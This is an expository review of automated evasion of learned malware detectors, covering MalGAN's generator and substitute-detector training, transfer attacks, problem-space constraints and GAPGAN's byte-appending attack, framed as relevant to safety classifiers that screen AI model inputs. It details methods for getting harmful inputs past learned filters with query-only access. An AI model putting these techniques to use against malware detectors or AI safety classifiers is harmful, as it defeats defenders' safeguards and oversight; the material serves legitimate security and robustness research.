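# Evasion of learned malware detectors by generated inputs, and what it implies for classifiers that guard AI systems

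## How a learned classifier decides what to let through

Malware is software built to harm a computer or its user, such as spyware that steals passwords or ransomware that locks files and demands payment. Many malware detectors are now learned classifiers, which get their rules for labelling a program malicious or benign from training on large collections of labelled files, rather than from people who write the rules by hand. Malware authors respond with evasion, which means changing a harmful input so that the classifier labels it harmless, without altering the classifier itself. Since a system called MalGAN appeared in 2017, researchers have automated evasion by training neural networks to alter malware until a detector passes it.

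Companies that run large AI models use a similar filter, called a safety classifier. This is a learned classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of an AI model (the guarded model) for misuse, such as a request for help with a weapon. It mostly classifies conversations, while a malware detector classifies program files, but both compare a score with a threshold, and both face people who want to get past them. How much the malware results imply for safety classifiers depends on how similar the two are.

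### Signatures and learned detection

The older way to recognise malware is by signature. An antivirus company collects malicious files, its analysts write a rule that identifies each small family, and the product checks every new file against those rules. This method catches only malware that somebody has already collected and confirmed (Ling, Wu and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, 2021). A signature usually misses a new program even when it does the same thing as an old one (Raff, Barker and colleagues, *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, 2017). New files also arrive quickly. The security company Kaspersky detected an average of 467,000 malicious files a day in 2024 (quoted in Eljamal and Hendawi, *Bytes to Threats*, 2026).

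A learned detector is trained on labelled examples, and the labels come largely from existing antivirus products. In *EMBER*, Anderson and Roth (2018) released data on 1.1 million Windows programs. They labelled a file malicious if more than 40 antivirus vendors reported it, and benign if none did. By their own account, this makes the files relatively easy to classify, because it excludes the doubtful ones, and detection rates on the dataset should be read with that in mind. Training adjusts the classifier until its labels match the given ones, in the hope that it will also work on files nobody has catalogued. Anderson and Roth state that this requires the new files to follow a distribution similar to the training data. Someone who alters a file to evade the detector deliberately breaks that condition.

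Even without such an attack, some malware initially evades every product that scans it. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) used VirusTotal, a service that runs each submitted file through about 70 antivirus products, to collect 6,315 malicious files that no product flagged at first. When the files were scanned again at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. These products combine signatures, heuristics and machine learning, so all three methods together missed the files on the first scan. Joyce and colleagues also found that their own learned detector performed well on new versions of known malware families and clearly less well on new families.

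### Reading the file and running it

Static analysis examines a file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer the analyst can throw away afterwards), and records the files it opens, the addresses it contacts and the settings it changes.

Raff and colleagues avoided running programs to classify them, even though behaviour is what makes a program malicious, partly because running every file takes a lot of computing power. Some malware also detects the instrumented environment and changes its behaviour while it is there. The environment may also differ from a real victim's machine, which would make the recorded behaviour a poor guide to what the program would do on that machine.

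Static analysis uses fewer resources than dynamic analysis and can stop a file before it runs. But Anderson and Roth mention that static detection is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can read every possible program and always determine whether it is malicious. Programmers can also pack a file by compressing or encrypting most of its contents, which hides them until the program starts. Malware writers often do this, but so do makers of ordinary software, so a detector that treats every packed file as malicious will make many mistakes.

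Real antivirus protection combines several analyses. Lucas, Pai and colleagues write in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* that static analysis is often the first line of defence, and that an attacker also has to evade each of the other components. An attack that evades a static detector in the laboratory has therefore defeated only one layer.

### Feature lists and raw bytes

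A classifier works on numbers, so the file must first be converted into numbers. One approach uses features that experts choose by hand, often the system functions a program calls. A Windows program normally opens a file or contacts a server by calling functions from the operating system's libraries, and the program file usually contains a table of the functions it imports. That table roughly summarizes what the program can do. The simplest encoding gives each known function one position in a long list, with a 1 if the program uses it and a 0 if it does not. Ling and colleagues explain that one can read the calls from the file or log them while the program runs.

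The EMBER list is richer, with 2,351 numbers per program (2,568 in the 2024 edition). Anderson and Roth compress the imported functions into 1,024 of these numbers, and the rest describe library names, section sizes, header fields, byte counts and statistics about the text in the file. Their classifier is a collection of decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about those numbers, and it adds the trees' outputs to get a score.

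Such lists take expertise to design, and malware often breaks the format rules that the extraction software depends on. To avoid using them, Raff and colleagues built MalConv, a detector that takes in a file's raw bytes, up to about two million of them. Many later papers on evasion have used MalConv as a target.

MalConv first replaces each byte, a number from 0 to 255, with a vector of eight numbers learned in training. It does this because bytes with close values, such as 65 and 66, are not similar in any useful sense, and the same value can be part of an instruction, a letter of text or a dot in an icon. *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) explains that short files are padded at this stage so that the input always has the same length.

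MalConv then applies 128 convolutional filters to successive windows of 500 bytes. Each filter is a small set of learned weights that responds strongly to a particular pattern. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) reports that the windows do not overlap, so each filter produces 4,000 responses for a file of two million bytes, one per window. A second set of filters acts as a gate, multiplying each response by a factor between 0 and 1.

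The network then keeps only each filter's highest response anywhere in the file, an operation known as max-pooling, which leaves 128 numbers. Raff and colleagues chose this for two reasons. First, the contents of a Windows program can sit in almost any order without a change in meaning, so position is a poor guide. Second, the fragment that reveals malware may occur only once, for example where someone has injected malicious code into an otherwise normal program, and averaging over the whole file would obscure it. The final layers combine the 128 numbers into one output between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the file is malware. In the basic set-up, the classifier labels a file as malware if the output is 0.5 or more.

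After training on 400,000 files, MalConv reached 88.1% accuracy on one test collection and 89.6% on another, with malicious and benign files weighted equally. Training on two million files raised these figures to 94.0% and 90.9%. Lucas and colleagues cite 98.5% for the same design on a third collection. Much of that spread probably comes from differences between the collections, and Raff and colleagues warn that comparing accuracy figures from different datasets is not meaningful.

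### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Accuracy is a poor measure of a working filter because it combines two different mistakes, missing malicious inputs and flagging harmless ones. The classifier gives each input x a score f(x). The filter's operator chooses a threshold t, and the filter flags x if f(x) ≥ t. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious inputs that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Raising t lowers both rates.

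Suppose a filter detects 95% of malicious files and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which is its false positive rate. If it screens one million files, of which 1,000 are malicious, it raises 950 true alarms. It also flags 999 of the 999,000 harmless files, so more than half of its alarms are false. If only 100 of the million files were malicious, it would raise 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

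The table applies the published rates of three detectors to the same million files. The two rows for Anderson and Roth show one detector at two thresholds, with the false positive rate at the upper limit they report. Eljamal and Hendawi's detector is a transformer that works on raw bytes. Transformers are the type of neural network behind today's language models.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms |
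|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Roth, strict threshold (0.871) | 92.99% | 0.1% | 930 | 999 |
| Anderson and Roth, looser threshold | 98.2% | 1% | 982 | 9,990 |
| Joyce and colleagues, baseline | 94.48% | 1% | 945 | 9,990 |
| Eljamal and Hendawi | 98.58% | 1.94% | 986 | about 19,400 |

Loosening Anderson and Roth's threshold catches 52 more malicious files but produces 8,991 more false alarms. Eljamal and Hendawi's detector has an accuracy of 98.35%, but at the threshold they used, about 95% of its alarms in this example would be false. A stricter threshold would lower that share but miss more malware. MalConv, which they retrained for comparison, had a false positive rate of 3.56%.

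False alarms take up analysts' time, and Raff and colleagues cite an estimate that characterising a single file can take more than ten hours. If a product deleted files without asking an analyst, false alarms would break working software. Many detection tasks therefore require false positive rates below 0.1%, according to Joyce and colleagues, and Lucas and colleagues describe the detection rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% as a standard measure for malware detectors.

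A high threshold also helps the attacker. At a threshold of 0.871, a malicious file that starts with a score of 0.95 gets through if it loses 0.08, whereas at a threshold of 0.5 it would have to lose more than 0.45. How much work each drop takes depends on the classifier, but the smaller drop is easier. When harmful inputs are rarer or false alarms do more harm, the operator needs a higher threshold and so has to let through files with higher scores.

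### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. For every network and picture they studied, they found a change that was hard to see, including changes that made a network label every photograph in one set "ostrich".

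Alterations chosen by a search can do far more damage than random noise. In a test on handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Much fainter alterations found by the search reduced the accuracy of the networks they targeted to zero. Typical inputs, even badly damaged ones, seldom hit a classifier's weak spots, so a good test result is little evidence of how the classifier will perform against someone searching for those spots.

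Altered malware has to do what the original did, but it doesn't matter whether a person can see the change. Lucas and colleagues write P(x) for the set of all permitted variants of an input x. Evasion means finding an x′ in P(x) whose score f(x′) is below the threshold t, although f(x) ≥ t. For an image, P(x) contains every picture that looks the same to a person. The set is harder to work with for a program, because carelessly changing a single byte is likely to make the whole file useless.

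How the attacker searches P(x) depends on access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, and can compute the gradient, which shows how to change each number in the input to lower the score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the classifier's answers. Ling and colleagues describe a wide range of "gray-box" cases in between. They also note that researchers disagree on whether an attack still counts as black-box if the answers include a probability as well as a label. With a probability, the attacker can see whether a failed attempt came closer to succeeding, which a label alone doesn't show.

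### Transfer between models

Keeping a classifier's weights secret gives it limited protection, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this early on, even between networks trained on separate data. Across their digit classifiers, between 2% and 87% of the examples made against one model also fooled another.

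An attacker with only black-box access to a classifier can still attack it through transfer. The attacker sends inputs to the target, records the answers, and trains a substitute on them. The attacker can see the substitute's weights, and so can run a white-box attack on it and send the resulting inputs to the real target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, did this to classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. With 800 queries to each, they got misclassification rates of 96.19% on Amazon's and 88.94% on Google's. They list both content filters and malware detection among the systems that such attacks might bypass.

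Their results on handwritten digits were more mixed. Decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the altered digits, depending on which kind of model the alterations had targeted, while a deep neural network misclassified between 1% and 38%. A majority vote among five different classifiers still failed on up to 44%. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) reports one explanation from earlier work, which is that effective alterations align with the weights of the model under attack, and related architectures have similar weights. Transfer rates vary between models, and a rate from digit recognition does not predict the rate between two malware detectors.

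### Generative adversarial networks

The searches above work on one input at a time. A trained generator is a network that can produce altered inputs in bulk. MalGAN takes its design and part of its name from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014) to make artificial data, such as images, that resemble real data.

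A GAN consists of two networks. In the original form the generator G takes in random numbers z and turns them into a sample, say a picture of a face. The discriminator D takes in a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection and not from G. Training pushes D to label both sorts correctly, and pushes G to produce pictures that D labels wrongly. Goodfellow and colleagues compare G to counterfeiters and D to the police, with each side's progress forcing the other to improve. In symbols, D's training raises and G's training lowers the quantity

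V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where E stands for an average, in the first term over real samples x and in the second over random inputs z. The first term is high when D gives real samples a high probability, the second when D gives generated ones a low probability. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) classes this as a zero-sum game: whatever one network gains, the other loses.

Goodfellow and colleagues show that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator D outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of x among real and generated samples. If an image is three times as likely to be real as generated, this D outputs 0.75. The generator does best when the two distributions are identical, in which case D outputs 0.5 for every sample and does no better than guessing.

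In practice, training can go wrong well before that point. Early on, G's pictures are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty. Small changes to G then barely change log(1 − D(G(z))), so G gets almost no signal about how to improve. Goodfellow and colleagues instead train G to maximise log D(G(z)), which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at the start. If G trains for too long without an update to D, it can also collapse to a few outputs that D accepts and lose the variety of the real data.

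A deeper reason for the instability is that real training does not meet the assumptions behind the proof that the game converges. The proof assumes that training can adjust the distributions themselves and that D reaches its optimum at every step, whereas real training alternately adjusts the weights of two neural networks. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out that the problem is then nonconvex for the generator and nonconcave for the discriminator, so the classical convergence guarantees do not apply. This is a serious gap for someone who wants realistic faces, but an attacker can tolerate it, because a generator is useful for evasion as soon as enough of its output gets past the detector, whether or not the game reaches an equilibrium.

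## How MalGAN trains a generator against a detector it can only query

The generator in an ordinary GAN makes samples from random numbers, but a malware author starts with a program that a detector catches and needs a version that evades it. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, adapted the GAN to this task and called the result MalGAN. Their attacker can submit programs to the detector and receives only a label, malicious or benign, without a probability. The attacker knows which features the detector uses, but not its weights or even what type of classifier it is.

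MalGAN consists of two neural networks. The generator alters the malware, and a substitute detector learns to imitate the real one, which Hu and Tan call the black-box detector. The black-box detector returns only a label, which provides no gradient, so the generator trains on the substitute's gradient instead.

### The generator and the add-only rule

Hu and Tan describe each program by a list m of binary features, one for each of 160 operating-system functions. MalGAN works only on this list, not on the program file.

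The generator takes in m together with a short list z of random numbers between 0 and 1. Because of z, it can turn one piece of malware into many different altered versions. Its output o is a list of 160 numbers between 0 and 1, one per feature. MalGAN rounds each of them to 0 or 1, which gives a list o′, and combines that with the original:

m′ = m OR o′.

The altered program m′ has every feature of the original, plus every feature that the generator picked. So the generator can add features but never remove them. Hu and Tan impose this rule because removing a feature may break the malware. For example, a program that no longer calls the function for writing files can't write files. They assume that extra calls don't change what the program does.

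Rounding removes the gradient that the generator needs for training. If the generator's output for some feature moves from 0.70 to 0.71, the rounded value stays at 1, so the gradient is zero. During training, MalGAN therefore replaces the rounded list with max(m, o), which takes the larger of the two numbers in each position. Where m has a 1, the result is 1 regardless of the generator's output, and where m has a 0, the result is the generator's unrounded output, which training can raise or lower.

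### A toy detector

A made-up detector with four features shows why adding features to a program can be enough to evade detection. It weights the features +2, +1.5, −1 and −1.5, adds up the weights of those that are present, and flags any program that scores above 1.5. A malicious program with only the first two features, m = (1, 1, 0, 0), scores 3.5, so the detector flags it.

Suppose the generator outputs o = (0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.8), which rounds to (0, 1, 1, 1). Combining this with m gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The low value for the first feature has no effect because the program already has that feature and keeps it. The new score is 2 + 1.5 − 1 − 1.5 = 1.0, so the program passes. Either addition alone would have failed, with scores of 2.5 and 2.0. Removing the first feature would also have worked, since the score of 1.5 is not above the threshold, but it might have broken the program.

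The evasion depends on the two negative weights, which make the detector treat the third and fourth features as evidence that a program is benign. Training tends to produce such weights for functions that are common in ordinary software and rare in malware. They help the detector classify files that nobody has tampered with, but a malware author can call the same functions. If all four weights were positive, adding features could only raise the score, and MalGAN's generator could not evade the detector. Monotonic classifiers are based on this idea.

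Ling and colleagues describe a simpler attack, EvnAttack, which ranks functions by how strongly each one indicates malware or harmless software. It then adds functions that indicate harmless software or removes ones that indicate malware. EvnAttack chooses these changes one at a time for each program and relies on the detector's probability. MalGAN needs only the detector's labels and uses a trained network to choose the changes.

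Labels can be enough because an attacker can compare them across many programs. In the toy case, adding the third feature to (1, 1, 0, 0) doesn't change the label, so that comparison doesn't show the feature's effect. But a program with only the first feature scores 2 and gets flagged, while adding the third feature lowers its score to 1 and it passes. A substitute trained on many such labels can learn that the third feature lowers the score, and the generator can then use that feature in programs that need more than one addition to pass.

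### The substitute detector and the training loop

The substitute takes in a feature list x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is malware. The attacker trains it on altered malware from the generator and harmless programs that the attacker has collected. The attacker first runs every program through the black-box detector, then trains the substitute on the detector's labels rather than the true ones. Altered malware that gets past the detector is therefore labeled benign in the substitute's training data.

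Training lowers the quantity

L_D = −E_benign[log(1 − D(x))] − E_malware[log D(x)],

where the first average runs over the programs that the black-box detector labelled benign and the second over those that it labelled malware. The loss is large when the substitute confidently disagrees with the black-box detector. If the black-box detector passes a program and the substitute gives it a 0.9 probability of being malware, that program contributes −log(0.1), or about 2.3. If the substitute gives it 0.1, the contribution is about 0.1.

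The generator has its own loss,

L_G = E[log D(G(m, z))],

where G(m, z) stands for the altered program and the average runs over real malware m and random inputs z. Training lowers this too, which means lowering the probability of malware that the substitute assigns to the altered programs.

The two networks train in turns, and each round goes as follows:

1. MalGAN draws a batch of malware, and the generator produces an altered version of each program.
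2. It draws a batch of harmless programs.
3. The black-box detector labels both batches.
4. The substitute's weights change so as to lower L_D.
5. The generator's weights change so as to lower L_G.

In an ordinary GAN, the discriminator gets harder to fool as the generator improves. MalGAN's substitute detector is instead trained to match the black-box detector, which does not change during the attack. When the black-box detector passes an altered program, the substitute learns to pass it too. Because neither detector adapts to resist the generator, evading them is much easier than producing a realistic face. The black-box detector changes only when its owner retrains it, and Hu and Tan report that MalGAN learned to evade it again in each of ten rounds of retraining.

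The substitute also keeps learning from the kinds of programs the generator is currently producing, which are the ones it must classify accurately to train the generator. As the generator changes, it produces programs with unusual combinations of features, the black-box detector labels them, and the substitute trains on those labels. Hu and Tan consider this feedback the main difference between MalGAN and earlier methods.

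### Results on six detectors

Hu and Tan downloaded 180,000 programs from a program-sharing website, about 30% of them malware. They attacked six detectors trained on this collection. Two of them, logistic regression and a support vector machine, are closely related to the toy detector. The others were a single decision tree, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network), and a majority vote among the other five detectors.

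The experiments used two data splits, each with 20% of the programs held out for testing. In the first, MalGAN and the black-box detector both trained on the remaining 80%. In the second, each trained on a separate 40%. The table gives the detection rates on test data before and after MalGAN altered the malware.

| Detector | Shared training data: before | After | Separate training data: before | After |
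|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
| Vote of the five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

When the generator and detector were trained on the same data, the detection rate fell from 92–96% to 0–0.2%. When they were trained on separate data, no detector caught more than 2.11% of the altered malware. The generator had not seen the test programs in training, so it had learned a way of altering malware that also worked on new programs.

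Hu and Tan attribute the small differences between detectors to how closely each one resembles a neural network. They argue that the substitute, which is a neural network, can imitate logistic regression, the support vector machine and the multilayer perceptron very accurately. Trees work differently, so the substitute imitates them slightly less well, and the tree-based detectors catch a few altered programs. The vote failed completely because a majority of its members, three of five, are easy to imitate.

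Hu and Tan expect a real attack to fall between the two set-ups, since malware authors and antivirus companies collect separately but draw partly on the same public sources. That seems too generous to the attacker, because even the separate training sets were random portions of one collection from one website, so they had the same mix of programs. An antivirus company's collection could differ much more from the attacker's. Hu and Tan also report detection rates without false positive rates, so it is unclear whether these detectors would raise few enough false alarms to be usable as filters.

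In training against the random forest, the detection rate fluctuated and took about 40 passes through the training data to come close to zero. Hu and Tan attribute this to the usual instability of GANs. They tested the version of the generator that had done best on a separate validation set, so the instability did little harm to the final figures.

### Comparison with a gradient search

An alternative to training a generator is to search for changes to one program at a time. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) did this for Android apps a year before MalGAN. Its attacker knows all the weights of the neural network. At each step, the search uses the gradient to find the absent feature whose addition would do most to make the app look benign, and adds it. The search stops when the network labels the app benign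 or when 20 features have been added.

Grosse and colleagues added entries only to the app's manifest, the file that lists an app's components and the permissions it requests, because new entries there do not interfere with the code. The average malicious app in their data had 62 features, so adding 20 kept it within the normal range. The search got between 35% and 84% of previously detected malware past the detector, depending on the network.

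Hu and Tan adapted this search to a black-box attack on a random forest by training a substitute neural network to imitate the forest and running the search on the substitute. The forest still detected 90.96% of the altered programs in the test set. When they retrained the substitute on the altered programs at every step, detection fell to 46.18% on the training programs but stayed at 90.12% on the test programs. MalGAN had reduced a random forest's detection rate to below 1%.

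Hu and Tan's explanation starts with the substitute's training data. The substitute had learned to imitate the forest on ordinary programs, but after several additions the altered programs no longer resembled those. Its classifications of them bore little relation to the forest's, so they misled the search. Retraining corrected this for the training programs, but the correction did not carry over to new ones. Hu and Tan add that a neural network can represent more complex alterations than a step-by-step search.

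The first part of this is convincing, since retraining the substitute halved detection on the training programs. The second part has less support, because Hu and Tan compared the methods on only one type of detector and used their own adaptation of a method designed for an attacker who can see the weights. The result shows that the search transfers badly from a neural network to a random forest in this set-up. It doesn't show that generators beat gradient searches in general, and a later test found the opposite.

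### Later tests of MalGAN

In *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019) rebuilt MalGAN from its description and tested it against neural-network detectors for Android apps. On one dataset, the detector missed about 5% of the malware before it was altered and none afterward. On the other, 77% of the altered malware got through, but that dataset had only 398 apps, so the test set contained around 50 malicious ones.

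In the same study, the gradient search of Grosse and colleagues evaded the detector more often than MalGAN on both datasets, with success rates of 33% and 100%. The search had access to the detector's weights, which MalGAN lacked, but that explains less easily why it changed so many fewer features. It added about 2 features per app on the first dataset and 14 on the second, while MalGAN changed about 227 out of 500 and 164 out of 330.

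MalGAN has no limit on how many features it may add, as Podschwadt and Takabi point out, and neither of its losses penalises additions. Hu and Tan do not report how many of the 160 features their generator added. The published figures don't show whether the near-zero detection rates come from changes fitted to each program or from a crude method, such as adding the same large block of functions to every program.

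*Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) reports a second test of MalGAN, on 20,000 Windows programs, again with 160 features and shared training data. Detection rates after the attack ranged from 0.43% for logistic regression to 61.31% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a program according to the most similar ones in its training data. A random forest detected 31.80%, compared with 0.19% in the original experiment.

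Some of that gap is probably due to shorter training. Hoang and colleagues trained MalGAN for 20 passes through the data, while the detection rate in the original experiment took about 40 to approach zero. They were also using it as a baseline for their own method, so they had little reason to maximize its performance. Still, one of their results fits badly with Hu and Tan's explanation of which detectors are easy to fool. The multilayer perceptron, itself a neural network, caught 37.15% of the altered malware, while the decision tree caught only 6.33%.

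Their own variant, Mal-D2GAN, adds a second detector next to the substitute and uses a different loss function. The second detector learns to tell the generator's output from harmless programs, as the discriminator does in an ordinary GAN, so the generator also has to make its programs resemble harmless ones. Against Mal-D2GAN, none of eight detectors caught more than 2.38% of the altered test programs. Near-total evasion on feature lists was therefore not limited to Hu and Tan's data, but MalGAN's own evasion rate varies a great deal with the data, the detector and the training.

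### What the attacker has to know

MalGAN's attacker knows the detector's complete list of features. Ling and colleagues note this but still class the attack as black-box. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) classes it as gray-box because of that knowledge.

Hu and Tan defend the assumption by arguing that an attacker can find out what features the detector uses. If swapping the function names listed in harmless and malicious test programs changes most of the verdicts, the detector must be using those names. This is a reasonable way to discover the kind of features, but in the experiments MalGAN had the exact list of 160 functions. The test would not easily reveal which 160 of the thousands of Windows functions to include.

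Kawai and colleagues dealt with this in a 2019 variant called Improved MalGAN. According to Ling and colleagues, it gives the attacker and the detector different lists of functions. Louthánová, Kozák and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection*, mention a second correction, which is that Improved MalGAN trains on a single piece of malware instead of the large collection used by the original. That is closer to the situation of someone who has written one malicious program and wants to get it past a detector.

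The attack also takes many queries. Hu and Tan give no count, but it can be roughly estimated. When MalGAN shared the detector's training data, it trained on about 32,000 malicious programs, and the detector had to label a new altered version of each one on every pass. Forty passes would take about 1.3 million queries, not counting the harmless programs. Papernot and colleagues had used 800 queries for each commercial classifier they attacked.

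Whether 1.3 million queries are realistic depends on where the detector runs. Hu and Tan assume that malware authors can get a copy of the detector, and someone who runs an antivirus program on their own computer can query it as often as they like. A cloud service may charge for every query and may stop answering a customer who sends suspiciously many.

### Feature lists and working malware

MalGAN outputs a list of 160 ones and zeros. Hu and Tan did not turn any of these lists back into a program, so they could not check whether an altered program would run, still do harm, or yield the intended features when a detector read the actual file. MalGAN works in what is usually called feature space (the numbers a classifier receives) rather than problem space (the files people run).

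The 2020 survey calls the attack infeasible in real life for this reason. It also says that neither the programs nor the features in the experiments represent what security products deal with. The features certainly cover less than the EMBER list, which also has numbers for other parts of the file. Adding functions to a real program also changes some of those numbers, whether or not the change helps the attacker.

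The add-only rule makes it plausible that a working program could be built from MalGAN's output, since a programmer can usually add a function call without deleting anything. But the added call must not disrupt what the program does. Hu and Tan (2017), in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms*, extended their approach to detectors that examine the order of a program's calls, and again most of the altered malware went undetected. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* points out that the generator in that attack can insert the call that ends a program into the middle of the malware. The altered sequence might well evade the detector, but the malware would shut down before it had finished.

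## From feature lists to files that still run

MalGAN produces only lists of features. To use such a list, a malware author would have to build a program that has exactly those features and still works as malware. Later researchers either worked out when that is possible or altered the bytes of real files instead.

### Why a feature list may match no program

A feature-based detector first uses a feature mapping φ to turn a file z into a list of numbers x = φ(z). An attack in feature space, such as MalGAN, looks for a change δ so that the detector classifies x + δ as benign. The attacker then still needs a file z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ. Finding one means running φ backwards, which Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues call the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019).

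The problem barely arises with images, because the numbers are the pixels, so changing the list changes the picture. With programs, φ usually has no inverse, because many files share the same list and there are many lists that no file could produce. The EMBER features, for example, include both the imported functions and a count of each byte value in the file. Importing another function normally adds its name to the file, which changes the byte counts. So a list in which only the functions change probably doesn't match any program that still does what the original did.

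Even when the altered numbers can be turned back into a file, the file may not run. Some detectors convert a program into a greyscale picture, with one pixel per byte, and classify the picture. Ling and colleagues describe an attack called ATMPA, which alters such pictures with methods from image recognition. The alterations fool the detector but destroy the program's structure, so it no longer runs. Ling and colleagues require an altered file to follow the file format, to run, and to do the same harm as before. Meeting the first requirement doesn't guarantee the second, because flipping a single bit in a program's stored data usually leaves the format valid but can easily make the program crash.

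### Four constraints and side effects

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that any attack in problem space must meet. One is the set of available transformations, meaning the changes the attacker can make to a file automatically. An attacker may be able to add code but not remove any, which is why MalGAN has an add-only rule.

The altered program must also behave as the original did. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues treat two programs as equivalent if they give the same results on a chosen set of tests. The reliability of a claim that an attack preserves behaviour therefore depends on the quality of those tests.

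Plausibility means that the altered file looks genuine to a person who inspects it, which is hard to check automatically. Finally, the changes must survive preprocessing. For example, a tool may remove code that can never run, before the detector classifies the file. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attack by Grosse and colleagues on Android apps fails this requirement because a defender can find and delete added permissions that the app never uses.

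Meeting these constraints usually changes other features too. To add a function call that works, a programmer has to supply valid inputs for it and perhaps include another library. Pierazzi and colleagues call the resulting changes side-effect features and write them as η. If T is the sequence of changes that the attacker makes to the file, the detector receives

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

The toy detector from the account of MalGAN illustrates the effect of η. It flagged programs that scored above 1.5, and adding two features brought a malicious program down to 1.0. Suppose that the code needed for those two features also adds a fifth feature, with a weight of +0.8. The real file then scores 1.8 and the detector flags it, although the generator's feature list would have passed. If the fifth feature had a negative weight, the side effect would help the attacker. In general the attacker can't calculate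 η in advance, and the same code can have different side effects in different programs.

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an attack in problem space exists only if there is an attack in feature space that obeys the limits real files impose. They prove the converse under the extra condition that the attacker can produce every permitted change to the features without side effects. That condition holds roughly for images but seldom for programs. MalGAN's near-zero detection rates therefore meet a necessary but not sufficient condition for evasion with real files.

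The gap can still be small in practice. Pierazzi and colleagues built an attack that copies code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, where it never runs. They tested it on a dataset of about 170,000 apps, assuming the attacker knew everything about the detector. The attack produced an evasive version of every detected malicious app, except where the app-modifying software crashed. Modifying an app usually took less than 100 seconds.

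The attack also worked against Sec-SVM, a hardened detector that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. The attack had to add more features, but it succeeded just as often, and the altered apps differed little in size and other statistics from those that evaded the ordinary detector. Because one piece of borrowed code can bring many features with it, counting the features an attacker must change, a common measure of robustness, overestimated the protection Sec-SVM gave.

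### Bytes that do not affect the program

Attacks on raw-byte detectors such as MalConv avoid much of this difficulty. Some bytes in a program file have no effect on what the program does, and an attacker can add more. The detector reads these bytes along with the rest, so an attacker can alter its input without changing the program's behaviour.

The attacker also knows exactly what the detector will receive, because the detector's input is the file itself. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore treat the side effects as zero for *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, an early attack of this kind. But the other constraints still apply. Pierazzi and colleagues note that this attack did not address plausibility and that a defender could undo it by removing redundant bytes before classification.

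### GAPGAN

*Black-Box Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Based Malware Binaries Detection with GAN* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) applied MalGAN's approach to bytes. Its system, GAPGAN, has a generator that takes a malicious file and produces a block of new bytes to add to it. As in MalGAN, the attacker sees only the detector's labels and trains the generator against a substitute detector. The networks calculate with continuous numbers, but bytes are whole numbers, so small changes would disappear in the conversion. Part of the training method is meant to limit that loss.

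Yuan and colleagues trained a separate MalConv detector on each of four datasets. The table shows GAPGAN's attack success rate for different amounts of added bytes. This rate is the share of previously detected malware that the detector missed after alteration.

| Dataset | Average malware size (bytes) | 1% added | 2.5% added | 5% added | 10% added | 20% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,715 | 64.66% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
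| 2 | 80,707 | 6.28% | 36.10% | 77.78% | 98.21% | 100% |
| 3 | 126,276 | 2.15% | 18.14% | 43.27% | 72.89% | 88.95% |
| 4 | 117,812 | 4.13% | 30.99% | 53.49% | 76.88% | 87.41% |

The paper's headline result, a 100% success rate with 2.5% added bytes, holds only for dataset 1, which has the smallest files. On the other three datasets, adding 2.5% got between 18% and 36% of the malware past the detector.

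The percentages may also make GAPGAN's changes look smaller than they were. Yuan and colleagues measure them against "the total length of the data for detection", and their MalConv takes an input of two million bytes. If that is the base, 2.5% is 50,000 bytes, almost the length of the average malicious file in dataset 1, and 10% is 200,000 bytes, about two and a half times the length of the average malicious file in dataset 2. They explain the better results on short files by saying that the added bytes make up a larger proportion of them, which fits a fixed number of added bytes better than one that shrinks with the file.

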